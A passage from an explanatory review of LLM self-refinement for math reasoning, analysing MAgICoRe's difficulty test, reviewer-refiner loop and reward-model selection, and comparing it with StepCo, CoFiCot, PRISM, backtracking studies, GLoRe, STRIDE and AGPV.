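6. A weighted vote over these 40 gives an answer. The system then repeats the test from step 3, and a problem that is still hard goes through another round, up to a limit of three.

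The solver, reviewer and refiner are the same language model, either Llama-3-8B or GPT-3.5, with different prompts. Chen and colleagues used existing reward models, InternLM-7B as the ORM and Math-Shepherd-7B as the PRM, so no part of the system needs further training.

### Scoring the samples

The solver samples at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and some randomness is necessary because the test in step 3 relies on disagreement among the solutions.

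Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each, which MAgICoRe gets by multiplying the PRM's step scores. *A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists two other common choices, the lowest step score and the last one. Multiplying penalises long solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.60, while three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70 give 0.63, even though the shorter solution contains the most doubtful step.

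### Telling easy problems from hard ones

The test has two conditions, one about the quality of the most common answer and one about how strongly the reward models' scores favour a single answer. For the quality condition, Chen and colleagues group the solutions by final answer and average the reward scores in the largest group. The condition holds if this average is at least as high as the average over all samples, so it fails when the solutions behind the most common answer have relatively low scores.

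For the confidence condition, each answer A gets a weight, which is its share of the total reward score:

p(A) = total score of the solutions that give A ÷ total score of all solutions

The entropy H measures how evenly the weight is spread over the answers. It is 0 when one answer has all the weight, and it grows as the weight spreads out. A sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then turns it into a confidence C between 0 and 1:

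H = −Σ p(A) log p(A)

C = σ(2(1 − H))

The condition holds if C is at least 0.5. The system checks both conditions separately with the ORM and the PRM. Refinement stops as soon as either condition holds, so a problem counts as hard only while both fail.

The table shows two invented cases. In the first, most solutions to the yogurt problem give the correct answer, $75. In the second, the solutions to a harder problem give four different answers.

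| Problem | Answer | Solutions | Average score | Total score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | $75 | 24 | 0.70 | 16.8 | 0.7 |
| Yogurt | $37.50 | 10 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Yogurt | $150 | 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Harder | A | 20 | 0.24 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Harder | B | 9 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Harder | C | 8 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Harder | D | 3 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

With natural logarithms, the yogurt problem gives

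H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

C = σ(2 × 0.20) = 0.60

so the confidence condition holds. The quality condition holds too, because the solutions for $75 average 0.70 and all 40 solutions average 0.60. The harder problem gives

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28

C = σ(2 × −0.28) = 0.36

and the confidence condition fails. Answer A has half the votes, but its solutions average 0.24 against 0.30 overall, so the quality condition fails as well and the problem goes to the reviewer.

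Chen and colleagues describe 0.5 as a natural threshold that needs no tuning, but it still reflects a choice about how much disagreement to tolerate. That amount depends on the base of the logarithm, which their formula leaves open. C equals 0.5 when H equals 1, which corresponds to about 2.7 equally weighted answers with natural logarithms and exactly two with base-2 logarithms. In base 2, the yogurt problem has an entropy of 1.16 and a confidence of 0.42, so it would fail the condition it passed earlier.

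The formula can also rate a problem as easy when the solver is wrong or undecided. If all 40 solutions give the same wrong answer, H is 0 and C is 0.88, so the problem counts as easy and never goes to the reviewer. If the solutions split between only two answers, H can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, and C can't fall below 0.65, so even an exact tie counts as confident. The test is useful for finding problems on which the solver's answers are scattered, but it will miss a mistake that the solver makes consistently unless the reward models score those solutions low enough to spread the weight over several answers.

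### Review and refinement

For a hard problem, the system writes the PRM's score after each step in the form "(Score: 2/10)", where 10 means the step is entirely correct and 0 means entirely incorrect. It gives the reviewer this scale and tells it to focus on steps that score below 6, identify the error in each, and explain how to fix it without proposing a new solution. The system then gives the refiner the question, the solution and this feedback, and tells it to fix the error and solve the problem again.

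Chen and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, with Llama-3-8B in all three roles. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise the value of the house by 150%. How much profit does he make? The correct answer is $70,000, because the house is now worth $80,000 × 2.5 = $200,000 and he spent $130,000 in total.

| Step | Solver's working | Step score | Reviewer's comment |
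|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The house is worth $120,000 after repairs. | 2/10 | Error in how the step treats the 150% |
| 2 | The repairs cost $50,000. | 2/10 | Correct |
| 3 | The profit is 120,000 − 80,000 − 50,000 = $30,000. | 3/10 | Error; it should be 200,000 − 80,000 − 50,000 = $70,000 |

Step 2 copies a fact from the problem but scores only 2/10, because Math-Shepherd's scores reflect the chance of reaching the right answer, which is already low after step 1. The reviewer's prompt presents the same number as a measure of correctness. Here the reviewer disagreed with the low score and confirmed that the repairs cost $50,000. The refiner then recalculated the value of the house as $200,000 and got the right profit.

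In this example, the reviewer located the error, but its explanation of step 1 is muddled because it treats "increased by 150%" and "150% higher" as different, though they mean the same thing. Its comment on step 3 is more useful because it gives the correct calculation and final answer, although the reviewer was told not to propose a new solution. The refiner mostly had to fill in the working. The repair therefore depended on the reviewer being able to solve the problem, and the low scores may have helped by prompting it to look again.

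In another example, steps that are correct but don't help solve the problem get high scores. The problem is to find how many different battalions of 4 upper-class and 8 lower-class soldiers can be formed from 5 upper-class and 10 lower-class soldiers. The solver first subtracts to find how many soldiers of each class are left over, 1 and 2, and both steps score 9/10. It then counts the arrangements of the leftover soldiers and gets 3. Only this last step falls below 6, with a score of 5/10. After feedback from the reviewer that the problem is about ways of choosing soldiers, the refiner computes 5 × 45 = 225, the correct answer.

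### How a correct solution becomes a wrong one

The same prompts can also spoil a good solution. In one problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The solver correctly computed 180 and 126 for the second and third months, and each of these steps scored 10/10. It then added up the total, 366, but this step scored 6/10. The reviewer called the last step mostly correct and suggested stating the calculation more explicitly. The refiner rewrote the whole solution. It assigned the 126 downloads to the second month, subtracted the 30% reduction again to get 72 for the third, and reached a total of 258.

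No step in the original scored below 6, so the reviewer had no low score to explain. But its prompt requires feedback on every step, so it commented on presentation. The refiner's prompt then included an instruction to fix "the error" when there was none. Neither prompt includes an option to leave a solution unchanged. Huang and colleagues had found the same problem in 2023 with prompts that presume a mistake, and the step scores did not prevent it here.

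The same thing happens in a MATH example from Chen and colleagues. The solver correctly added three values of a function and got 14/3, with step scores of 10 and 7. The reviewer suggested adding intermediate steps for clarity. The refiner then recalculated the values, got two of the three wrong, and gave a total of 3. A weak model can make new arithmetic mistakes each time it rewrites a full solution, even in steps the reviewer hadn't questioned.

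### Keeping the best 40 of 80

After each round, the loop uses ORM scores to choose which 40 solutions to keep from the 40 rewritten ones and the 40 they came from, so a bad rewrite doesn't automatically replace the original. The table shows this with four solutions to the yogurt problem instead of 40, again with invented scores.

| Solution | Original answer | ORM score | Rewritten answer | ORM score |
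|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $37.50 | 0.30 | **$75** | **0.70** |
| 2 | $37.50 | 0.40 | **$37.50** | **0.50** |
| 3 | **$75** | **0.60** | $37.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | $150 | 0.20 | **$75** | **0.55** |

*The four solutions with the highest scores, in bold, go on to the next round.*

The refiner repaired solutions 1 and 4 and damaged solution 3. The damage had no effect because the ORM scored the original solution 3 above its rewrite. This selection treats a rewrite and its original separately, so it can keep both versions of a solution or neither.

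Chen and colleagues use the ORM here to avoid overfitting, which in this case means improving the score without improving the solution. The PRM's scores have already shaped the reviewer's feedback. Suppose the PRM wrongly gives high scores to steps written in a certain style. Feedback based on those scores will push the refiner towards that style, and selection by the same PRM would then favour the rewrites that adopted it. A separate ORM can reject those rewrites, as long as it doesn't have the same bias.

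After selection, the 40 remaining solutions vote. Each solution rᵢ with answer yᵢ contributes a weight V(rᵢ), and the system picks the answer with the largest sum:

ŷ = argmax over y of Σ V(rᵢ), summed over the solutions with yᵢ = y

Plain self-consistency sets every V to 1. In the small example, with ORM scores as weights, the original solutions total 0.70 for $37.50 and 0.60 for $75, so the wrong answer wins. After the round, $75 wins with 1.85 to 0.50 for $37.50.

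MAgICoRe's weights are the sum of the ORM's and the PRM's scores, so the PRM also affects the final answer, and guiding and selecting are only partly separate. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy on MATH was 46.0% with the combined weights, 45.4% with the ORM alone and 45.0% with the PRM alone. These gaps amount to three and five problems out of 500, so the evidence for combining the scores is weak.

Selection also affects the test that decides whether to continue. When the ORM removes low-scoring solutions, the remaining weight often falls on fewer answers, which lowers H and raises C. A problem can therefore change from hard to easy even if the refiner has repaired nothing. If the ORM favours a wrong answer, the loop will stop early and return it.

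### Results after one round

Chen and colleagues tested MAgICoRe on GSM8K, SVAMP (another set of grade-school word problems), 500 problems from MATH, and the mathematics questions from two general exams (MMLU and SAT). The baselines that choose among independent samples used 120 samples per problem. "Self-Refine, 40 runs" means running Self-Refine on 40 solutions and voting on the results. For both versions of Self-Refine, the table shows the round Chen and colleagues selected as best.

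| Method | MMLU | MATH | SVAMP | GSM8K | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | | | |
| One solution | 50.4 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 80.1 | 58.2 | 57.1 |
| Self-Refine | 49.8 | 24.0 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| Self-Refine, 40 runs | 62.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| Self-consistency, 120 samples | 63.0 | 40.6 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| Best-of-120 | 62.6 | 41.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
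| MAgICoRe, one round | 67.3 | 46.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| **GPT-3.5** | | | | | | |
| One solution | 62.5 | 37.2 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 66.6 |
| Self-Refine | 61.1 | 37.4 | 77.9 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 66.4 |
| Self-Refine, 40 runs | 70.1 | 49.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| Self-consistency, 120 samples | 70.4 | 51.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 77.1 |
| Best-of-120 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 87.8 | 77.3 |
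| MAgICoRe, one round | 73.7 | 57.2 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 80.3 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

MAgICoRe leads in every column after a single round. The 4.0-point advantage over Self-Refine reported in the abstract is against the 40-run version with Llama-3-8B. The gap over Self-Refine on a single solution is 17.1 points, but most of that comes from having many samples, since voting alone adds almost 14 points to a single attempt.

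MAgICoRe gains more when the solver leaves more room for improvement. On MATH, it beats best-of-120 by 4.6 points with Llama-3-8B and by 6.6 points with GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, where the baselines were already around 90%, it gained a point or less. The SAT set has only 220 questions, so its 2.6-point lead there with Llama-3-8B amounts to about six questions.

These results are from 2024, and the models were weak even then. The benchmarks are now largely saturated, with current models solving nearly all of GSM8K and MATH. The peer-reviewed version, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2025, covers seven reasoning datasets instead of five, but it still uses Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 and reports the same overall gains.

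### How much comes from choosing what to refine

To see what the difficulty test contributes, Chen and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to compare MAgICoRe with two simpler versions, one that settled every problem by weighted vote and one that refined every problem.

| Method | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote on every problem | 64.7 | 44.0 |
| Refinement on every problem | 60.9 | 38.8 |
| MAgICoRe, one round | 67.3 | 46.0 |

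Refining every answer cut accuracy on MATH from the vote's 44.0% to 38.8%, or from 220 correct answers to 194 out of 500. Refinement therefore spoiled at least 26 correct answers, about 12% of them, and more if it fixed any wrong ones. Refining only the hard problems instead raised accuracy 2.0 points above the vote's. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a loop should leave probably correct solutions alone.

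The comparison also shows that about half of MAgICoRe's advantage over self-consistency on MATH and MMLU comes from weighting the votes by reward model scores, which requires neither a reviewer nor a refiner. On MATH, self-consistency with 120 samples scored 40.6%. Weighting the votes raised this to 44.0%, and selective refinement added another 2.0 points. On MMLU, weighting added 1.7 points and refinement added 2.6.

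Chen and colleagues then varied the test. They tried each condition alone, and they also asked Llama-3-8B whether a problem needed refinement, using either a yes-or-no label or a confidence score.

| How the system identifies hard problems | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Label from Llama-3-8B | 65.2 | 45.0 |
| Confidence score from Llama-3-8B | 64.7 | 44.4 |
| Quality condition only | 66.4 | 43.6 |
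| Confidence condition only | 66.1 | 44.2 |
| Both conditions | 67.3 | 46.0 |

Each condition alone worked better than asking the language model on MMLU, but on MATH the label from Llama-3-8B beat both single conditions. The paper's conclusion that each condition alone is better therefore doesn't hold on MATH. There, each condition alone did about as well as never refining, probably because a single condition sends too many problems to the refiner. When the system uses both conditions, it refines a problem only if the problem fails both, so fewer correct answers are at risk.

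People also assigned each MATH problem a difficulty level from 1 to 5. If levels 1 and 2 count as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, 86.3% of the problems that MAgICoRe classed as hard were hard, and it identified 67.6% of all the hard problems. Asking Llama-3-8B for a label identified only 10.3% of the hard problems, and using its confidence scores classed every problem as easy. The model's overconfidence explains why the confidence-score version in the table did almost the same as voting on every problem.

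The loop should refine a problem when the vote has produced a wrong answer, and human difficulty levels are only a proxy for that. It should refine a level-1 problem that the solver gets wrong and skip a level-5 problem that the solver gets right. A better evaluation would report how many wrong votes the test catches and how many right ones it sends to the refiner.

### Related and later systems

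Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) described a simpler design, StepCo, in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, which appeared within weeks of MAgICoRe. StepCo works on one solution instead of 40. It uses a Llama-3-8B model trained to estimate the probability that each step leads to the right answer. In each round, the system finds the first step that falls below a threshold and gives the solver that step with its probability, but no written review. The solver rewrites that step and all that follow. The loop ends when every step passes or after five rounds. Later rounds search only from the last flagged step onward, so the system never revises a step it has accepted.

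StepCo has no separate difficulty test, but it leaves a solution unchanged if every step passes the threshold, which has a similar effect. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, Wu and colleagues report that StepCo changed wrong answers to right ones on 13.7% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 5.3%. Both percentages are shares of all questions, since adding 13.7 to the single-attempt accuracy of 78.6% and subtracting 5.3 gives StepCo's final accuracy of 87.0%. Over the five rounds, the repair rate was therefore 64% and the damage rate 6.7%.

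At that starting accuracy, a loop loses accuracy unless its repair rate is at least 3.7 times its damage rate. StepCo's ratio was 9.5. Self-Correct, a baseline in which the model reviews its own answers without step scores, repaired 44% of wrong answers but damaged 18% of right ones, a ratio of 2.4. Its repair rate was fairly good, but it damaged so many right answers that its accuracy fell to 73.6%.

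With GPT-4o, StepCo averaged 94.1% over eight mathematics datasets, compared with 91.7% for best-of-10. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the averages were 84.7% and 80.1%, so StepCo's advantage was about half as large with GPT-4o.

The most direct successor to MAgICoRe is CoFiCot, introduced in *Not All Queries Need Deep Thought* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It uses the same two language models, the same two reward models, 40 samples and the same formula for C, but it sorts questions into three classes: easy when C is above 0.6, medium between 0.3 and 0.6, and hard at 0.3 or below. The yogurt problem, at 0.598, would just miss being easy. On a question with four options, H can't exceed ln 4, so C can't fall below 0.32 and the question can never count as hard by this measure.

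CoFiCot weights the confidence measure and two others equally. One is how far the average score of the majority answer exceeds the average over all 40 solutions. On this measure, a problem counts as easy if the lead is at least half a standard deviation. The other is the language model's estimate of how many steps the problem will take. Medium problems get up to two rounds of refinement and hard ones up to three. The refinement resembles StepCo's, in that the system keeps the steps before the first one that scores below 0.5, corrects that step, and regenerates the rest. As in MAgICoRe, it then keeps the 40 of 80 solutions that the ORM scores highest.

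CoFiCot averaged 75.0% with Llama-3-8B and 80.5% with GPT-3.5 on the same five datasets. MAgICoRe had reached 74.2% and 80.3% after one round, and slightly more than CoFiCot after three. A second group therefore got similar accuracy from similar parts, which supports the general design. Zhang and colleagues criticise MAgICoRe for "prohibitive latency" but leave it out of their main accuracy table. Their baseline accuracies match those of Chen and colleagues to the decimal on every dataset, which suggests that they reused the earlier numbers, so CoFiCot doesn't independently confirm the size of the gain over voting.

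*PRISM* (2026), which presents a system of the same name, is the best source of evidence from newer models and harder problems. Its main experiments use gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with different prompts to write solutions, score their steps and rewrite the solutions. The system starts with ten solutions and runs five rounds on every problem, without testing the problem's difficulty.

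It guards against damage by checking each rewrite. If the original solution has a score s, between 0 and 1, and the rewrite has a score s′, PRISM accepts the rewrite with probability

min(1, (s′/s)^(1/0.8))

A rewrite that scores higher always replaces the original. One that lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4 has a 42% chance of being accepted, and one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.025 has about a 1% chance. Accepting some lower-scoring rewrites keeps the solutions varied and allows for scoring errors. When a few solutions hold most of the total score, PRISM also copies those solutions and drops weak ones, but it caps the copies so that one solution can't dominate. About one rewrite in ten is made with an instruction to try a different approach.

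The table compares it with other methods using gpt-oss-20b on two mathematics competitions from 2025, AIME and HMMT, and on 120 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond.

| Method | AIME | HMMT | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 58.9 | 44.4 | 59.7 |
| Majority vote over 10 solutions | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 |
| Vote weighted by step scores, no refinement | 77.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
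| SciMaster: critique and rewrite without scores, majority vote | 84.4 | 70.0 | 63.4 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation: merge solutions repeatedly, majority vote | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 |
| PRISM, majority vote | 87.8 | 72.2 | 71.7 |
| PRISM, vote weighted by step scores | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, from *PRISM*.*

Refinement contributed far more here than in MAgICoRe. Weighting the votes by step scores made almost no difference before refinement, while five rounds of PRISM added more than 10 points on each competition. Much of that gain doesn't depend on the scores, because SciMaster, which critiques and rewrites solutions without them, also helped a great deal on the competitions. On the science questions, PRISM beat the majority vote by about six points, while SciMaster fell below it. Recursive Self-Aggregation, which also uses no step scores, beat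 PRISM on HMMT.

PRISM also departs from MAgICoRe's rule that one scorer should guide the repair and another should select. It uses the same step scores to guide rewrites, choose which to accept and weight the final vote. Replacing the weighted vote with a plain majority vote lowered accuracy by two to three points on the competitions and made no real difference on GPQA Diamond, so reusing the scorer for the final choice did no visible harm. The scores were still an imperfect guide to correctness, as the number of accepted rewrites correlated only weakly with the improvement in the share of correct solutions (0.15 on AIME, 0.17 on GPQA Diamond and 0.02 on HMMT).

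## Does pointing to the faulty step help a model repair its solution?

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can correct their errors when given the true location. They split self-correction into two tasks, finding the mistake and correcting the output, and tested each separately.

The BIG-Bench Mistake dataset has 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing a string of nested brackets. For the first four, at least three annotators without special training looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions.

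Language models did much worse on the same task. The best, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases, compared with 24.7% for PaLM 2 and 14.8% for GPT-3.5. These figures are for each model's best prompt overall, and accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, it scored 90.7% on the swapped objects but 10.3% on logical deduction. Prompts that judged every step separately also produced more false alarms, probably because each judgement is another chance to report a mistake.

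### Restarting from the true location

To test correction alone, Tyen and colleagues supplied the location from the labels and used a simple procedure called backtracking:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution at temperature 0.
2. The system deletes the first wrong step and everything after it.
3. PaLM 2 writes that step again at temperature 1, with up to eight tries to get a different step from the original.
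4. It writes the remaining steps at temperature 0.

Here, PaLM 2's prompt contains only the problem and the steps before the error, with no review or indication that it made a mistake. For comparison, Tyen and colleagues also restarted solutions from a random location.

| Task | Average steps | Repair rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Damage rate, true location | Damage rate, random location |
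|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Swapped objects | 5.4 | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

*Percentages, from Tyen and colleagues.*

Over all five tasks, 403 of 1,524 wrong answers were repaired when the prompt gave the true location of the error, compared with 190 when it gave a random location. The true location about doubled the repair rate, but nearly three quarters of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The relative advantage was largest on the brackets task, which has the longest solutions, so a random step is least likely to be the faulty one.

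*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) calls this result "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from correct steps requires only the ability the model used to write the original solution. The random restarts are also a fairly weak baseline, because many begin after the error and leave it in place, whereas a fresh attempt from the first step would always remove it.

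The system restarted only solutions with a wrong step, but some of these had still reached the right answer by luck. Restarting them from the error can replace that answer with a wrong one. In logical deduction, at least 39 of the 45 solutions with right answers contained a mistake.

A loop does more harm than good when the solver's accuracy is above a limit set by the repair and damage rates. When the model is given the true location of the error, this limit is 68% for word sorting and 87% for the swapped objects. Tyen and colleagues calculate that backtracking would raise accuracy on the swapped objects from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. These limits are rough because the damage rate for most tasks was measured on only 45 correct answers. A better solver would probably reach fewer correct answers by luck, which would lower the damage rate.

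### How accurate the location must be

In practice, a system has to find the error's location itself and will sometimes get it wrong. Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of different accuracy by using the true location a set share of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the repair rate exceeded the damage rate once the error-finder was right about 60–70% of the time.

That threshold suits a solver that gets half of its answers right, and a better solver needs a more accurate error-finder.

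Tyen and colleagues then trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find errors, training on four of the tasks and testing on the fifth. It beat a larger, prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6.0% to 37.7%, well short of the threshold. PRMs have improved since then. GPRM-14B finds the exact first error in about 70% of faulty Olympiad-level solutions, but it also flags errors in some correct solutions, a drawback that backtracking from true error locations doesn't have.

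### That, where and why

Backtracking uses the location only to decide where to cut. A written review can tell the refiner more. Suppose a solution to the yogurt problem has 60 ÷ 4 = 20 packs in step 3:

| What the review conveys | Example |
|---|---|
| That the solution is wrong | "The final answer is wrong." |
| Where it is wrong | "The first error is in step 3." |
| Why it is wrong | "Step 3 divides 60 by 4 and gets 20, but the result is 15." |

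An explanation as precise as the last one nearly contains the repair. If the refiner succeeds with it, that is partly because the reviewer has already solved that part of the problem.

Knowing only that an answer is wrong already helps a lot. The loop doesn't revise right answers, which is why the 2023 experiments with an answer key showed gains, and the model can search for an error knowing that there is one. Samanta and colleagues tested this with a system called Thought-ICS, in which the solver writes one step at a time. An outside check compares the final answer with the answer key. If the answer is wrong, the same model is told so and names the first faulty step. The system then deletes the solution from that step onward, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the answer is right, the model finds no error, or the rounds run out.

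Across eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, this gave a gain of 15–31% on answers known to be wrong. The check stops the loop at the first right answer, so part of the gain comes from repeated tries. A second comparison gives better evidence about location. Samanta and colleagues joined the same steps into continuous text and asked the model to quote the faulty passage instead of giving a step number. With numbered steps, the model corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions than with continuous text. They attribute the difference to more accurate locations, which fits Tyen and colleagues' finding that a true location works better than a random one.

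*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first mistake in students' solutions even when given a reference solution. A student may use a different method from the reference, so a model can't always compare the two line by line.

### Step scores against a single score

Chen and colleagues tested whether knowing the location of errors helps refinement in MAgICoRe, using Llama-3-8B and one round of refinement. They kept the difficulty test the same and changed what guided the refinement. In one version, the model rewrote its solutions without reward model scores. The other versions gave the reviewer random step scores, a single ORM score for the whole solution, or the PRM's actual step scores.

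| Version | MMLU | MATH | Problems behind true step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote, no refinement | 64.7 | 44.0 | 25 and 10 |
| Self-refinement without scores | 65.9 | 44.4 | 14 and 8 |
| Random step scores | 66.4 | 43.8 | 9 and 11 |
| One score for the whole solution | 66.8 | 45.2 | 5 and 4 |
| True step scores | 67.3 | 46.0 | – |

*Accuracy in percent. The last column converts the gaps to approximate numbers of problems, out of 974 for MMLU and 500 for MATH.*

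Refining with true step scores solves the most problems on both datasets, but only about five more than refining with a single score on MMLU and four more on MATH. Chance could easily produce gaps this small. If the two versions had disagreed on just 20 MATH problems and split them 12 to 8, 20 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven half the time. True step scores lead random scores by more, about nine problems on MMLU and eleven on MATH, so misleading scores probably do some harm. On MATH, refinement with random scores did slightly worse than no refinement.

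The comparison with a single score also changes which model does the scoring. The single score comes from InternLM-7B and the step scores from Math-Shepherd-7B, so one model may judge solutions better than the other. A cleaner test would take both kinds of score from the same model.

MAgICoRe's results are weak evidence that locating the faulty step helps, and most of its gain from refinement remains without step scores. Compared with the weighted vote, refinement with a single score solved about 20 more problems on MMLU and six more on MATH, while refinement with step scores solved about 25 and ten more. This small gap doesn't show that location is useless, because Math-Shepherd locates errors poorly and a reviewer with more accurate scores might gain more from them.

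### Refiners trained with and without a location

Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, trained two separate refiners and compared them. The global refiner reads the question and a draft solution, then writes a new solution. The local refiner also reads a marker for the first wrong step. In their notation, with question Q, draft A_D and error location E, the models learn

Global: p(A_R | Q, A_D)

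Local: p(A_R | Q, A_D, E)

where A_R is the refined solution. An ORM decides when a draft needs refining, and a second reward model decides where.

If the solver usually fails at division, an outcome reward model (ORM) may give a division problem a low score before the solver has written anything. This is why a second model, a stepwise ORM, was needed. It learns from the same kind of hard labels as Math-Shepherd, with eight completions per step.

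The completions also supply training examples for the local refiner. For the yogurt solution above, one example would pair a wrong solution that continues from step 3 with a correct one that continues from step 2, and mark step 3 as the error. The refiner therefore learns to repair a solution from the marked step without any written explanation.

On a test set of wrong drafts, the two refiners repaired a similar share, but mostly on different problems. Pointing to the faulty step seldom raised the overall repair rate by much, but it changed which solutions the refiner could repair. A local repair can keep useful work, while rewriting the whole solution can abandon an approach that would have failed. Any two separately trained refiners would also differ somewhat in which problems they repair, so the error's location doesn't explain all of the difference.

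Havrilla and colleagues then used the ORM to choose among the draft and the two rewrites. This raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65% and beat choosing the best of three independent samples. In their system, locating the error was most useful for producing a different candidate.

Both refiners still read the faulty draft, whereas backtracking deletes everything from the error onward. Deleting the faulty text may help. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) and *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that a wrong first step or answer left in the prompt can lower accuracy or prevent a correction.

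### The value of an explanation

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a training method, best separates locating an error from explaining it. It trains a solver and a reviewer together by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The solver earns a reward for a correct final answer, and the reviewer earns one for correctly judging whether the answer is right. Training them doesn't require human labels for individual steps.

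Ordinary reinforcement learning learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. STRIDE uses the review to create new starting points. When the solver fails and the reviewer correctly judges the solution wrong, STRIDE finds the first step the reviewer rejects in its written review. It then restarts the solver from that step and from every earlier one. The solver sees the reviewer's explanation when it restarts at the rejected step, and gets a prompt to continue from the valid steps so far when it restarts earlier.

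The earlier restarts allow for a reviewer that notices an error too late. They also allow for a step that was valid but led in a poor direction. Zhang and colleagues varied the restart points and the explanation separately:

| Restart points | Explanation | Accuracy on MATH | Failed attempts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | No | 74.6 | – |
| Rejected step only | No | 74.8 | 1.2 |
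| Rejected step only | Yes | 78.5 | 3.4 |
| Every step up to the rejected one | No | 79.1 | 3.8 |
| Every step up to the rejected one | Yes | 84.6 | 6.8 |

*Percentages, from *STRIDE*, on 500 MATH problems.*

Restarting from the rejected step without an explanation added 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. Including the explanation added another 3.7 points. Using more restart points helped about as much, even though it relies less on the exact location of the faulty step.

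The reviewer was poor at locating errors for much of training, which may explain why location alone added so little. Its accuracy, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 8% at the start to 68% at the end. The MATH scores also measure what the solver learned from training, since it answers the test problems in a single attempt with no review. The last column comes closer to measuring repair within a loop, and it shows the same pattern.

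STRIDE rewards the solver only for correct final answers, so a bad review can waste an attempt but doesn't directly reward a mistake. Even with an untrained reviewer, the solver reached 75.2% accuracy, slightly above ordinary training. When Zhang and colleagues added numerical rewards for individual steps to the full system, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.6%.

*MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning about images and text, supports the same conclusion with a test that involves no training. On 200 examples, showing several models a faulty chain of reasoning barely changed their accuracy. Marking the wrong step gave a modest but consistent gain, and naming the type of error gave the largest gain. The type of error reveals much less than a full explanation, so the gain can't come from a reviewer writing out the repair. But these labels were correct by construction, and a reviewer that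 guesses the reason for an error could mislead the refiner.

### Checking claims in order

Recent systems combine all three kinds of information. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, describe a loop called AGPV that works like this:

1. One agent turns the solution into an ordered list of claims that it can check one at a time.
2. A second agent checks them in order, running Python where it needs exact computation, and stops at the first claim that fails.
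3. A third agent summarises which claim failed, why it failed and where the correction should begin.
4. A corrector keeps the valid reasoning and derives the rest again from that point, also with access to Python.
5. The system writes or updates the list of claims for the new solution and checks it again, for up to three rounds.

The claims need not match the written steps. If a problem asks for all answers, the list includes a claim that the solution found them all. In one example, a problem asks for every real root of an equation, and the solution gives 2 and −1. Both satisfy the equation, so substituting them back reveals no error. But the working includes x² = 4, and the claim that the solution found every root of x² = 4 is false because −2 is missing.

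The system stops at the first failure because later claims may depend on it. The same ordering gives AGPV a conditional guarantee. Let P be the conditions of the problem, let c₁, …, cₙ be the claims, and let ⊨ mean "logically implies". Suppose each claim follows from the problem and the claims before it:

P ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cᵢ₋₁ ⊨ cᵢ for every i

Then the first claim follows from the problem, the second follows from the problem and the first, and so on, which gives

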